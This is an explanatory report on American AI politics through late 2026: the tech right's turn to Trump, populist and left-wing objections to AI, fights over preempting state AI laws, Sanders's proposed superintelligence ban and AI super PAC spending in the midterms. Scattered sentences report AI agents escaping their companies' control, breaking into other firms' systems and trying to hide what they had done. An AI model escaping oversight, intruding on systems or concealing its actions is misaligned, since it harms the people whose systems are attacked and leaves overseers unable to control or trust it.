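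Andreessen says his enemies are bad ideas rather than bad people. His list of them includes "existential risk", "tech ethics", "sustainability" and "trust and safety", which he considers names for a single six-decade campaign against technology. He treats AI safety researchers and AI ethics researchers as allies of each other, although the two groups compete. His main historical example is nuclear power. He blames its failure to spread on the precautionary principle, the idea that a technology should be held back until it is known to be safe, and calls this perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime.

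He also maintains that techno-optimism is "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy" and that its followers can be on the left or the right. Meyer (2023) disagreed in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. Andreessen's hostility to central planning and regulation supports Meyer's claim that the manifesto is political. Andreessen endorsed a presidential candidate within nine months of publishing it.

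### Why part of Silicon Valley moved towards Trump

Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, his partner in the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, still promised in *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024) to support politicians of either party who helped technology start-ups. They complained that regulators were holding back cryptocurrency companies and beginning to do the same to AI companies. They also accused the government of pressing banks to drop start-ups and preventing large companies from buying them. Eleven days later, they endorsed Trump on a podcast.

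Hetzner (2024) reported in *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* that Andreessen said a tax proposal had finally persuaded him to endorse Trump. President Joe Biden's Treasury wanted to tax unrealized capital gains (increases in the value of assets the owner has not sold) at 25 percent for people worth more than $100 million. Founders whose wealth consisted of shares in their own companies would have had to keep selling shares to pay the tax.

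The two investors' next complaint was about Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which included rules for the largest computing systems. They predicted that it would leave AI in the hands of a few big companies, which Andreessen compared to the oil cartel OPEC. He also claimed that White House officials had told them the government could classify areas of mathematics, as it had done with areas of physics in the nuclear era. Hetzner gives only Andreessen's account of that conversation. Their last complaint was about the treatment of cryptocurrency firms. Hetzner notes that they left out the industry's own part in attracting scrutiny, including the fraud at the exchange FTX.

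David Sacks, another investor, held a fundraiser for Trump at his San Francisco home in June 2024 that reportedly raised $12 million (Fortune, 2024). In an endorsement that day, quoted by Fox News, he cited economic policy, foreign policy, border policy and legal fairness, and did not mention AI. On television the next day, he blamed Biden's hostility to crypto and AI for the industry's shift toward Trump (Lopez, 2024, *Top Silicon Valley investor predicts 'cascade' of Trump support*). Sacks reportedly told his guests that the event had begun with a call from JD Vance, then a senator and formerly a technology investor (The Daily Wire).

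These investors disliked Biden's AI policy, but by their own account it was one of several grievances and probably not the largest. They also stood to gain financially from the changes they wanted on tax, crypto and AI. Other Silicon Valley investors organised for Kamala Harris.

### Trump's AI policy

The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation", as quoted by Fortune. Biden had aimed to address threats to civil rights and privacy as well as national security, TIME reported, so his order covered concerns of both AI ethics and AI safety researchers. It also required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it in January 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025) justified the repeal by saying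 that Biden's requirements would stifle private companies and threaten American leadership in technology.

In February 2025 Vance, by then vice president, told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. When a large established company asks for safety rules, he said, governments should ask whether those rules would benefit the public or the company. Andreessen had raised the same suspicion when he spoke of a cartel. Vance also promised policies that would favour workers, a concern of the party's populists.

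Trump made Sacks his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. The American Conservative credits Sacks and Andreessen with the administration's "maximalist ethos", which includes very light regulation and a national effort to build data centres. By September 2026 Sacks had left the post, but Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* said his views still influenced the administration.

The administration kept its general position when company leaders called for a slowdown that month. Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, Axios reported. In a post quoted by Texas Public Radio, the Defense Department contrasted "Americanism" with effective altruism and promised that the United States would remain dominant in AI.

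On 29 September, however, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. AI safety researchers have long wanted outside audits, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

### What the populist right fears

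Conservative sceptics oppose fast AI development for religious, economic, family and anti-monopoly reasons. A politician may have several of these reasons, but they lead to different policies.

The religious objection is that AI threatens human dignity and traditional ways of life, even if it works exactly as its makers intend. Many sceptics draw on Christian social thought, and they welcomed *Magnifica humanitas*, the Pope's encyclical on the dangers of AI and other technology. Steve Bannon and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson have spoken of threats to religious values.

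The economic objection is based on memories of factory closures between the 1980s and the 2000s. Sceptics fear that AI will displace workers as suddenly as foreign competition did. The American Conservative observes that they are vaguest about what to do on this issue because it is uncomfortable for Republicans. To protect jobs from automation, a government would probably have to restrict how companies use machines or pay displaced workers, and the party has traditionally opposed both.

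Concern for families has produced the most specific proposals. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, who has made opposition to AI a growing part of his political identity, introduced a bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal in October 2025 to ban AI companions for minors. These are chatbots designed to act as friends or partners. That December, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida asked his state's legislature to let parents see and control their children's conversations with chatbots. Governor Spencer Cox of Utah signed a law in 2025 that restricts what makers of mental-health chatbots may do with users' information.

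The anti-monopoly objection concerns who controls AI. Bannon warns of "technofeudalism", in which wealthy technology owners use AI to subjugate ordinary Americans. That fear leads him to propose a national organisation to regulate AI, which is unusual on the right. He also wants to slow AI development. He made both demands in September 2026 at the Pro-Human Assembly, a Washington conference where the socialist senator Bernie Sanders also spoke.

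None of these four objections depends on the possibility of human extinction. The American Conservative describes DeSantis and Cox as critics worried about workers, families and concentrated power. Brad Littlejohn, who advises a socially conservative AI policy group, told the magazine that AI was like a runaway train and that even its builders could not tell where it was going. The victims he named were children, workers and communities already suffering harm, although his comparison sounds like a fear of losing control.

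Bannon and Hawley come closer to the AI safety camp. Bannon signed the 2025 statement against superintelligence. Hawley and Blumenthal proposed in September 2025 that the Department of Energy test advanced AI for dangers including loss of human control. But Bannon and Hawley have built their public case mainly on jobs, children and the power of technology companies. Voters are much more likely to notice those harms, so the emphasis may reflect political judgement as much as belief.

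### The argument from China

The tech right's main answer to all these objections is that the United States is in a race with China. On this view, whoever builds the most advanced AI will have an economic and military advantage. Regulation would slow American companies without slowing Chinese ones, so it could hand that advantage to an authoritarian government. Andreessen argues more generally in his manifesto that technologically weak democracies lose to autocratic rivals.

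The argument is strongest against a unilateral halt to developing new models. It is weaker against measures such as a ban on companion chatbots for children, because the leading laboratories would lose some customers but their research would hardly change.

Bannon accepts that China is a rival but rejects the conclusion that the United States must race it on AI. "So why are we letting the Chinese Communist Party drive us?" he asked at the September conference. He would cut China off from all American AI technology. If that held China back, the United States could slow down and still keep its lead.

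His plan depends on the government being able and willing to keep advanced chips away from Chinese developers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt both. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for the technology company Tencent. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments. Chinese developers had also been renting time on restricted chips in data centres abroad, a loophole the department did not address until November.

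The sales are hard to reconcile with the claim that America must not lose any of its lead. Defenders of the sales reply that Chinese companies will remain dependent on American hardware if they can buy it, and will otherwise develop their own. Many Republicans in Congress were unconvinced. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the licensing records, and Speaker Mike Johnson supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal under discussion was a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips or letting it use them remotely. Those Republicans were closer to Bannon than to the White House on chip exports, although The American Conservative notes that the issue also causes divisions within both the optimist and sceptic camps.

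### The fight over preemption

Federal preemption of state AI laws is a better test of these alliances than speeches are, because politicians have to vote on it, sue over it or sign it. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, so most AI rules are state laws. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies. Canceling the state laws without replacing them would therefore remove much of the existing regulation.

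In the summer of 2025, Republicans tried to pass a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. The Republican-majority Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The party disliked preemption less than the margin suggests. Once the moratorium was certain to lose, its supporters had little reason to vote for it, and even Ted Cruz of Texas, who had championed it, voted to remove it. Still, the vote shows that few Republicans would openly defend a plan to cancel state protections without replacing them.

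Trump then pursued the same goal without Congress. In his executive order of 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws in court. He also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that a president has no power to eliminate state laws. A federal statute can override a state one, but an executive order can't do so by itself, which is why Trump had to rely on lawsuits and money.

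The administration's other steps in 2026 had the same weakness. In March the White House published a plan for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which only Congress could turn into law. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal regulation already implicitly overrides conflicting state AI laws. Butler's group replied that the commission had no authority to decide this.

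The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law. Before any judge ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker law based mainly on notices to consumers. The timing suggests that the suits mattered, though it doesn't prove that they caused the change. Connecticut's governor resisted industry pressure, signing a broad AI law in 2026 after the CCIA had asked him to veto it.

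The clearest conflict between Republicans was in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a state representative who once worked in sales at Google, proposed requiring developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days. His bill covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and placed the heaviest duties on companies that earn at least $500 million a year. It also protected employees who reported dangers and required plans to protect children who use chatbots.

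Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill passed a committee without dissent. The White House then wrote to the Republican leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died there. In June Fiefia challenged a sitting Republican state senator in a primary and won with 69.5 percent of the vote. The result does not show that voters chose him because of AI, but his dispute with Trump's White House evidently did not stop Utah Republicans from nominating him.

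Fiefia, a Republican, said in a debate that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states should keep control of matters such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His position combines AI safety researchers' concern about catastrophic risks with the conservative principle that states should govern themselves.

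Matt Schruers, the CCIA's president, argued in the same debate for one standard that companies could follow everywhere. He cited online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while limiting the personal information they may collect or keep. He said such conflicts would hurt small companies most and might lead them to withdraw from some states. His association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from a faster spread of AI. The association's economist assumed that faster spread, and no independent body has confirmed it.

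Their disagreement is partly about how fast AI is changing. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a compromise by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that would freeze state AI laws for three years. The Senate had rejected a ten-year moratorium, but Fiefia called even three years "a lifetime in AI". He and 202 other state lawmakers signed a letter in June opposing a three-year freeze, arguing that companies would use it in court to get state measures struck down.

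In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which applied only to developers of models above the threshold in Fiefia's bill. It would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports, but let them keep rules protecting minors. On 19 November, after Democrats had won both chambers of Congress, Trahan announced that she was changing the bill to "floor preemption", which makes the federal rules a minimum and lets states keep laws that protect people more. That removes much of what the industry wanted from preemption, since a company would still have to meet the strictest state's requirements.

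Obernolte had not agreed to the change by the end of November, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him, according to Lau and colleagues. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported that Obernolte hoped to pass the summer's bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. The bill would also give a federal centre for AI standards $100 million a year to develop and test safety rules.

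By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law preempting state AI laws. A Democratic majority in the new Congress could pass Trahan's version, but Trump could veto it. To override his veto, supporters would need two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. Democrats will hold about 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so they would need dozens of Republicans to vote against the president.

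## What elected Democrats and left-wing writers have said and done

Democrats wrote the first American laws meant to prevent an AI catastrophe. In the same years, writers in some of the left's best-known magazines described AI as a machine for guessing the next word. Politicians and writers on the left mostly agree that large technology companies have too much power and need regulation, but they have often disagreed about what AI can do and which of its dangers is worst.

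### From Biden's order to the state laws

President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, which Trump later revoked, addressed catastrophic risk by requiring developers to share safety test results for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the threshold Doug Fiefia later used in Utah. The order also told federal agencies to act on discrimination by algorithms and to study AI's effects on workers.

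Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, based California's SB 1047 almost entirely on catastrophic risk. His 2024 bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and were above the same computing threshold. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and withhold it if it posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm included mass casualties from a biological weapon, and cyberattacks on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

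California's legislature passed the bill, but Democrats were divided over it. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, and several other California Democrats in Congress opposed it. One of them, Zoe Lofgren, made a complaint common among AI ethics researchers, that the bill concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and neglected visible harms such as disinformation and discrimination. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill singled out large, expensive models and ignored how people used them, so a small model making high-stakes decisions would have escaped the rules.

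Exactly a year later, Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53. The bill addresses the same risks but relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish their methods for assessing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage. They must also report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and may not punish employees who report dangers.

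In New York, as in California, Democratic legislators voted to keep dangerous models off the market, but a Democratic governor would accept only a duty to disclose. Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the state assembly, wrote New York's RAISE Act to prevent disasters on that scale. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* called the resulting text "severely weakened".

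Other Democratic bills addressed AI's effects on workers and users rather than the risk of catastrophe. California's No Robo Bosses bill of 2025 would have restricted employers' use of software to discipline or dismiss workers, but Newsom vetoed it. The same month, he signed a law that requires makers of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide.

Company leaders' warnings in September 2026 led Democrats who might run for president to give catastrophic risk higher priority. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), Newsom ordered officials to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies, and Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced his own plan a week later.

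### Sanders's bills

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont who caucuses with the Democrats, at first focused mainly on jobs and the power of billionaires, though he was already worried about humans losing control of AI. In a CNN interview in December 2025, he asked what Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and others would do "when people have no jobs" (Bowden, *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development*). That month, in *Who Should be in Charge of the Transformation into an AI World?*, Sanders (2025) cited his staff's estimate that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. He also described "a very real fear" that a superintelligent AI could replace humans in controlling the planet.

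His first major AI bill of 2026 combined these concerns. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would halt the building or upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passed laws on three subjects:

- **Safety:** the government would have to review and approve AI products before release.
- **Jobs and wealth:** policies would have to prevent AI from displacing workers, and companies would have to share the wealth it generates with the public.
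- **Data centers:** new ones could not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and local communities could refuse them.

The bill opens with ten warnings about AI, most of them from company leaders. Six are mainly about jobs, one is about surveillance, and one is about a Louisiana data center that will use three times as much electricity as New Orleans. Only Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out" is solely about extinction. The bill also gives the net worth of five of the men it lists. Its case is therefore mainly about jobs, energy and corporate power, although a second list contains calls for a pause or regulation to protect humanity.

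The moratorium would be hard to lift, since Congress would first have to enact much of the progressive economic programme. Gizmodo considered the bill's chances slim under Trump. The bill would also ban exports of AI hardware to any country without comparable laws, which partly addresses the argument about racing China. Steve Bannon's plan to deny China American technology is similar, though Sanders would let a country regain access by regulating AI.

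In June, Sanders proposed a public wealth fund, financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* put the public's share at 50 percent, with a dividend of $1,000 for every American. "When a public resource generates wealth, the public should share in that wealth," Sanders said in his office's announcement, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. His argument is about ownership and does not depend on AI being dangerous. The fund is also in tension with his other bills, because a long pause in development would probably reduce the value of the public's shares.

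The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, is mainly about catastrophic risk. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. When he announced the bill three weeks before introducing it, his office cited that summer's escapes by companies' AI agents as the reason. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before building an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty". The sponsors compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully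 developing nuclear weapons.

Sanders and Casar have described superintelligence in two ways, which affects what their ban would cover. Their early summary, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, so the ban would also permanently outlaw AGI. Their later announcement, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, included only systems that exceed human abilities across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. Under the later description, a system that only matched human abilities would be subject to the pause and the approval process but not necessarily the ban.

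The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions, or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI. But if regulators read "deceive" literally, the ban could apply to existing systems, since some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to hide what they had done.

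A researcher in OpenAI's safety division endorsed the ban, as did a Google DeepMind engineer who considered an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of current development. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach". Casar told reporters that other critics, some of them in the industry, opposed a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill directs the government to seek such an agreement, but the domestic pause would take effect even without one.

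Other progressives took similar positions. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI in mid-September. The day after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for a pause and a ban on superintelligence. Representative Ro Khanna, who had opposed SB 1047 in 2024, asked for an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards.

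In early December, Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency, in a speech that Giella (2026) covered in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. He still listed threats to jobs, privacy, democracy and children, but Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* reported that his greatest worry was what advanced AI might do to the future of the human race. "I would rather be safe than sorry," he said. His reasoning is close to the precautionary principle that Andreessen attacks. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reported that Sanders planned to revive the bill in January, when the new Congress meets.

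### The Pro-Human Assembly

On 15 September 2026, Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other to nearly 300 people in a Washington ballroom. The Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 letter calling for a pause, organised the event. WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reported that the two men remained far apart on policy. Sanders talked about AI escaping human control, companies driven by profit, and a public with no say. He hoped that Trump and President Xi Jinping of China would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced development. Bannon wanted to cut China off and expel Chinese nationals from American laboratories. "We're not doomers," he said, but he would not let the companies do whatever they wanted.

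The assembly followed an earlier meeting in New Orleans, where participants from left and right drafted a Pro-Human AI Declaration. Catherine Bracy of TechEquity, a progressive advocacy group in California, attended. She wrote in *The Critics are Right* that she had never met 97 percent of the people there, who included religious leaders, right-leaning influencers and parents whose children chatbots had harmed. But she found that they shared her values about governing AI. The institute's 33 principles include keeping humans in charge and holding companies accountable. Sanders and Bannon can both accept such general principles, but a law would have to specify whether to negotiate with China or cut it off.

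### "The left is missing out on AI"

In February 2026 the writer Dan Kagan-Kans argued that left-wing intellectuals had failed to take AI seriously. His essay, Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, quoted four magazines:

- **The Nation** compared AI's knowledge to a calculator's.
- **The New Republic** wrote that chatbots "simply 'predict' the next word" and cannot think.
- **The New York Review of Books** called them plagiarists that rearrange fragments of old text.
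- **n+1** granted them "unrivaled pattern-processing power" but no intelligence.

He also cited the novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow, who calls AI a "spicy autocomplete machine", and a similar social media post with more than 70,000 likes.

Kagan-Kans accepts that language models predict the next word but denies that this limits what they can do. He argues that predicting well across an enormous amount of text probably requires a model to build some representation of the world the text describes. Developers also now train models to work through problems in steps and to give answers that people prefer, so he doubts that "predicts the next word" still fully describes them.

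He compares the dismissal of AI with conservatives' dismissal of climate change. Sceptics used to point out that carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04 percent of the atmosphere, which is true but does not show how much heat the gas traps. He argues that left-wing writers similarly offer a deflating description of how AI works as proof that it cannot matter much.

The comparison identifies a real error in reasoning, but it is unfair in two ways. Climate sceptics rejected a conclusion that most specialists accepted, whereas computer scientists still disagree about how far language models can go. The commercial incentives are also reversed, because oil companies profited when the public thought carbon dioxide was harmless, while AI companies profit when investors think AI is powerful. Distrust of the companies therefore leads people to believe in climate change but to doubt that AI is powerful.

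Kagan-Kans gives several reasons for the dismissal. The technology industry had recently promoted cryptocurrency, which the left-wing policy writer Matt Bruenig told him seemed useless for production. AI executives kept building a product they warned might destroy the world, which made their warnings hard to believe. Left-wing writers also got their view of AI from sceptical academics, above all the linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" paper. Bender argues that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. This is a claim of principle, which better performance would not refute, but Kagan-Kans thinks many people who repeat it mistake it for a measurement of what AI can do. He adds that the researchers most optimistic about AI had left universities for industry, so people who listened only to academics heard mainly from doubters.

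A historian commenting on the essay thought it focused on the wrong academics. The historian said that humanities scholars mostly worry about students using AI before learning to write and think, and that this worry makes sense only if the software works fairly well.

Kagan-Kans believes that writers who consider AI fake will wait for the financial bubble to burst instead of preparing for AI's effects. In the autumn of 2025, n+1 predicted that the bubble would burst and that progress, already slowing, would stall. The prediction about progress now looks wrong, since by the following summer AI agents were breaking into other companies' systems. Kagan-Kans thought politicians on the left were ahead of the intellectuals on AI. Bores told him that politicians hear about AI from worried constituents.

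### Merchant's and Bracy's replies

Brian Merchant, a technology and labour journalist, answered within about a week in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. He pointed to polls showing more concern than enthusiasm, successful campaigns against data centers, and popular support for AI laws in New York, Colorado and California. Americans had also cheered the actors and screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 to stop studios from using AI to undermine their jobs. He argued that the left drove much of this opposition by criticizing AI's effects on workers, energy use and artists' rights. He suspected that people who accused the left of ignorance wanted to change the terms of the debate.

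Merchant and Kagan-Kans could both be right, because Merchant is writing about public opinion and Kagan-Kans about magazines' understanding of the technology. But Merchant probably gives the left too much credit for public opinion. Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats in 2021 and 2023, and probably few of them got this worry from left-wing critics. Merchant acknowledges that AI executives spread much of the concern by talking about automating the world's jobs.

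Merchant doesn't believe AI is fake either. In a July 2026 conversation published by the Carnegie Endowment, he said he would not call it useless and saw little dispute that it can write code. In Hayes's *The AI Boom Is a Corporate Project. It Can Be Disrupted*, he told the interviewer that workers were facing "corporate automation" handed down from Silicon Valley. He objects to who controls the technology, and that objection would stand even if AI became far more capable.

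Bracy mostly sided with Kagan-Kans, but for a different reason. She confirmed from inside the movement that many progressives think AI's promoters have fooled the public. She argued that whether they are right does not matter politically, because AI is already changing society. She also thought the left's serious work on AI lacked emotional force. Progressives, she said, talk about "algorithmic bias" and "surveillance capitalism", while conservatives talk about children, relationships and the meaning of being human. She named Sanders, Senator Chris Murphy and the former transport secretary Pete Buttigieg as exceptions. TechEquity leads a Californian coalition of more than 40 groups, so her complaint was about how the left explains its policies, not a lack of them.

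Her claim that AI's future power does not matter politically holds for some policies, such as a rule on automated dismissals, which is worth having whether or not AGI is near. But a permanent ban on superintelligence makes little sense to someone who thinks nobody can build it, so progressives who disagree about whether superintelligence is possible will struggle to agree on Sanders's bill.

### Socialists who expect powerful AI

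Some socialists had made Kagan-Kans's complaint long before he did. In 2024 Garrison Lovely wrote a cover story about AI and existential risk for Jacobin, the best-known American socialist magazine, and summarised it in *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x risk*. He argued that the left, by failing to engage with AI, was giving up its chance to shape a technology that could remake society or destroy it. He compared the moment to unelected technology capitalists drafting a constitution for a new and extremely powerful country.

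Lovely's friends on the left told him that capitalism was the real misaligned superintelligence, an inhuman system that pursues profit regardless of what people want. This did not reassure him, because a society that cannot control its corporations has reason to worry about the more powerful systems those corporations build. *An AI Smarter Than the Humans Running Things Now?* (Common Dreams, 2026) makes the same comparison, calling the nightmare of superintelligence "a portrait of the boardroom with the clock speed turned up", but suggests that a truly intelligent machine might behave better than the people in charge.

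*AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Phillips, 2026), also written for Jacobin, rejected the idea that alarm about AI is "criti-hype", meaning criticism that helps the industry by exaggerating its product's power. Phillips wanted organised labour and state regulation to confront the danger together. Bruenig does not share the autocomplete view either. Kagan-Kans names another exception, the British socialist Aaron Bastani, who has long hoped that automation could free people from work.

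### How much the quotations prove

Kagan-Kans's quotations show that four magazines printed the autocomplete view, but not how often they printed it or whether they also published people who disagreed. He chose these quotations himself, as well as the ones from conservative magazines that he compared them with. A fairer test would take every article about AI in both sets of magazines over the same period and have readers classify each one without knowing where it had appeared.

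Several people on the left have independently made the same observation. Besides Bracy, Lovely and Phillips, the blogger jodi7768 asked "Where is the Left?" in *Missing from the Future* and found it absorbed in local fights over data centers, arguing only about the environment and the cost of living. Their agreement makes it likely that the dismissive view was common among left-wing writers and campaigners. It was much less common among left-wing voters, at least by autumn 2026, when most of Harris's voters took the danger to humanity seriously.

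Four Jacobin articles from September 2026 show how selective quotation can mislead, since a critic could cite two of them as evidence that socialists dismiss existential risk, or the other two as evidence that they fear it. On 8 September, Lovely argued in *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) that AI posed existential risks and that managing them meant confronting the industry's power. Eight days later, Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) dismissed warnings of extinction as a way to attract investment. Phillips's article appeared the next day. A week after that, Branko Marcetic argued in *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) that nobody needed to wait for a future catastrophe, since AI was already doing great damage.

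The Nation, one of the four magazines Kagan-Kans quoted, has since published *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, an article that plainly contradicts the dismissive view. It appeared after the summer's disclosures. One article does not establish a new editorial line, and it is unclear whether the other three magazines have changed theirs. The summer's incidents did not change Timnit Gebru's position.

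In Common Dreams' *The AI Emergency Is Already Here* (2026), a veteran of anti-war and anti-racist campaigns wrote that he had once considered AI less urgent than war or climate change. After OpenAI's agents escaped, he called the race to build more powerful AI "the most urgent threat humanity faces". He could change his mind about the danger without taking a side on whether AI understands anything, because a person can believe that a program only predicts words and still fear what it does with access to a computer.

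## Money and votes in the 2026 midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026, in the first general election in which groups devoted to AI policy spent heavily. The two richest groups relied on money from the AI industry. One wanted light regulation and the other stricter rules, but each supported both Republicans and Democrats. On the same day, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and sided against the industry in 40.

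### Three networks

The groups worked through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future opened in August 2025 to promote light regulation and federal preemption of state AI laws. Its mission statement, quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. Gage lists another $25 million from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna. The network copied Fairshake, a super PAC the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) describes the method as collecting a huge fund, spending it against candidates who favour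 rules the funders oppose, and giving to possible allies in both parties. Leading the Future has an arm for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission.

Public First started a few months later to oppose it. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, lead the group. HR NEWS (2026) gives its aims as transparency rules for companies with the most advanced models, export controls on chips, and preserving state AI laws. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit, Public First Action, by Gage's count. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's donations on elections. Dario Amodei also personally gave $1 million. Public First's super PACs are Jobs and Democracy, for Democrats, and Defending Our Values, for Republicans.

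Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together mainly attack candidates they consider close to the AI industry. Two Democratic operatives formed Guardrails Alliance in June 2026, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Its money comes from teachers' and professors' unions, employees of AI companies, and a former partner at Andreessen's firm. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, leads Tomorrow Together with Karthik Ganapathy. Gage classifies both groups as AI populists and writes that they want to make the industry's money a political liability for candidates who accept it.

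The two large networks were bipartisan in practice as well as on paper. Partway through the campaign, Leading the Future had spent $9.3 million supporting Republicans, $7.2 million supporting Democrats and $8 million opposing Democrats, according to Citation Needed. Judging by the amount, nearly all of the $8 million went to one New York primary. Leading the Future's donors were much more partisan in their overall giving. Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million to the elections, mainly to Republicans, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. The Brockmans gave $50 million, also mostly to Republicans.

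### How much they spent

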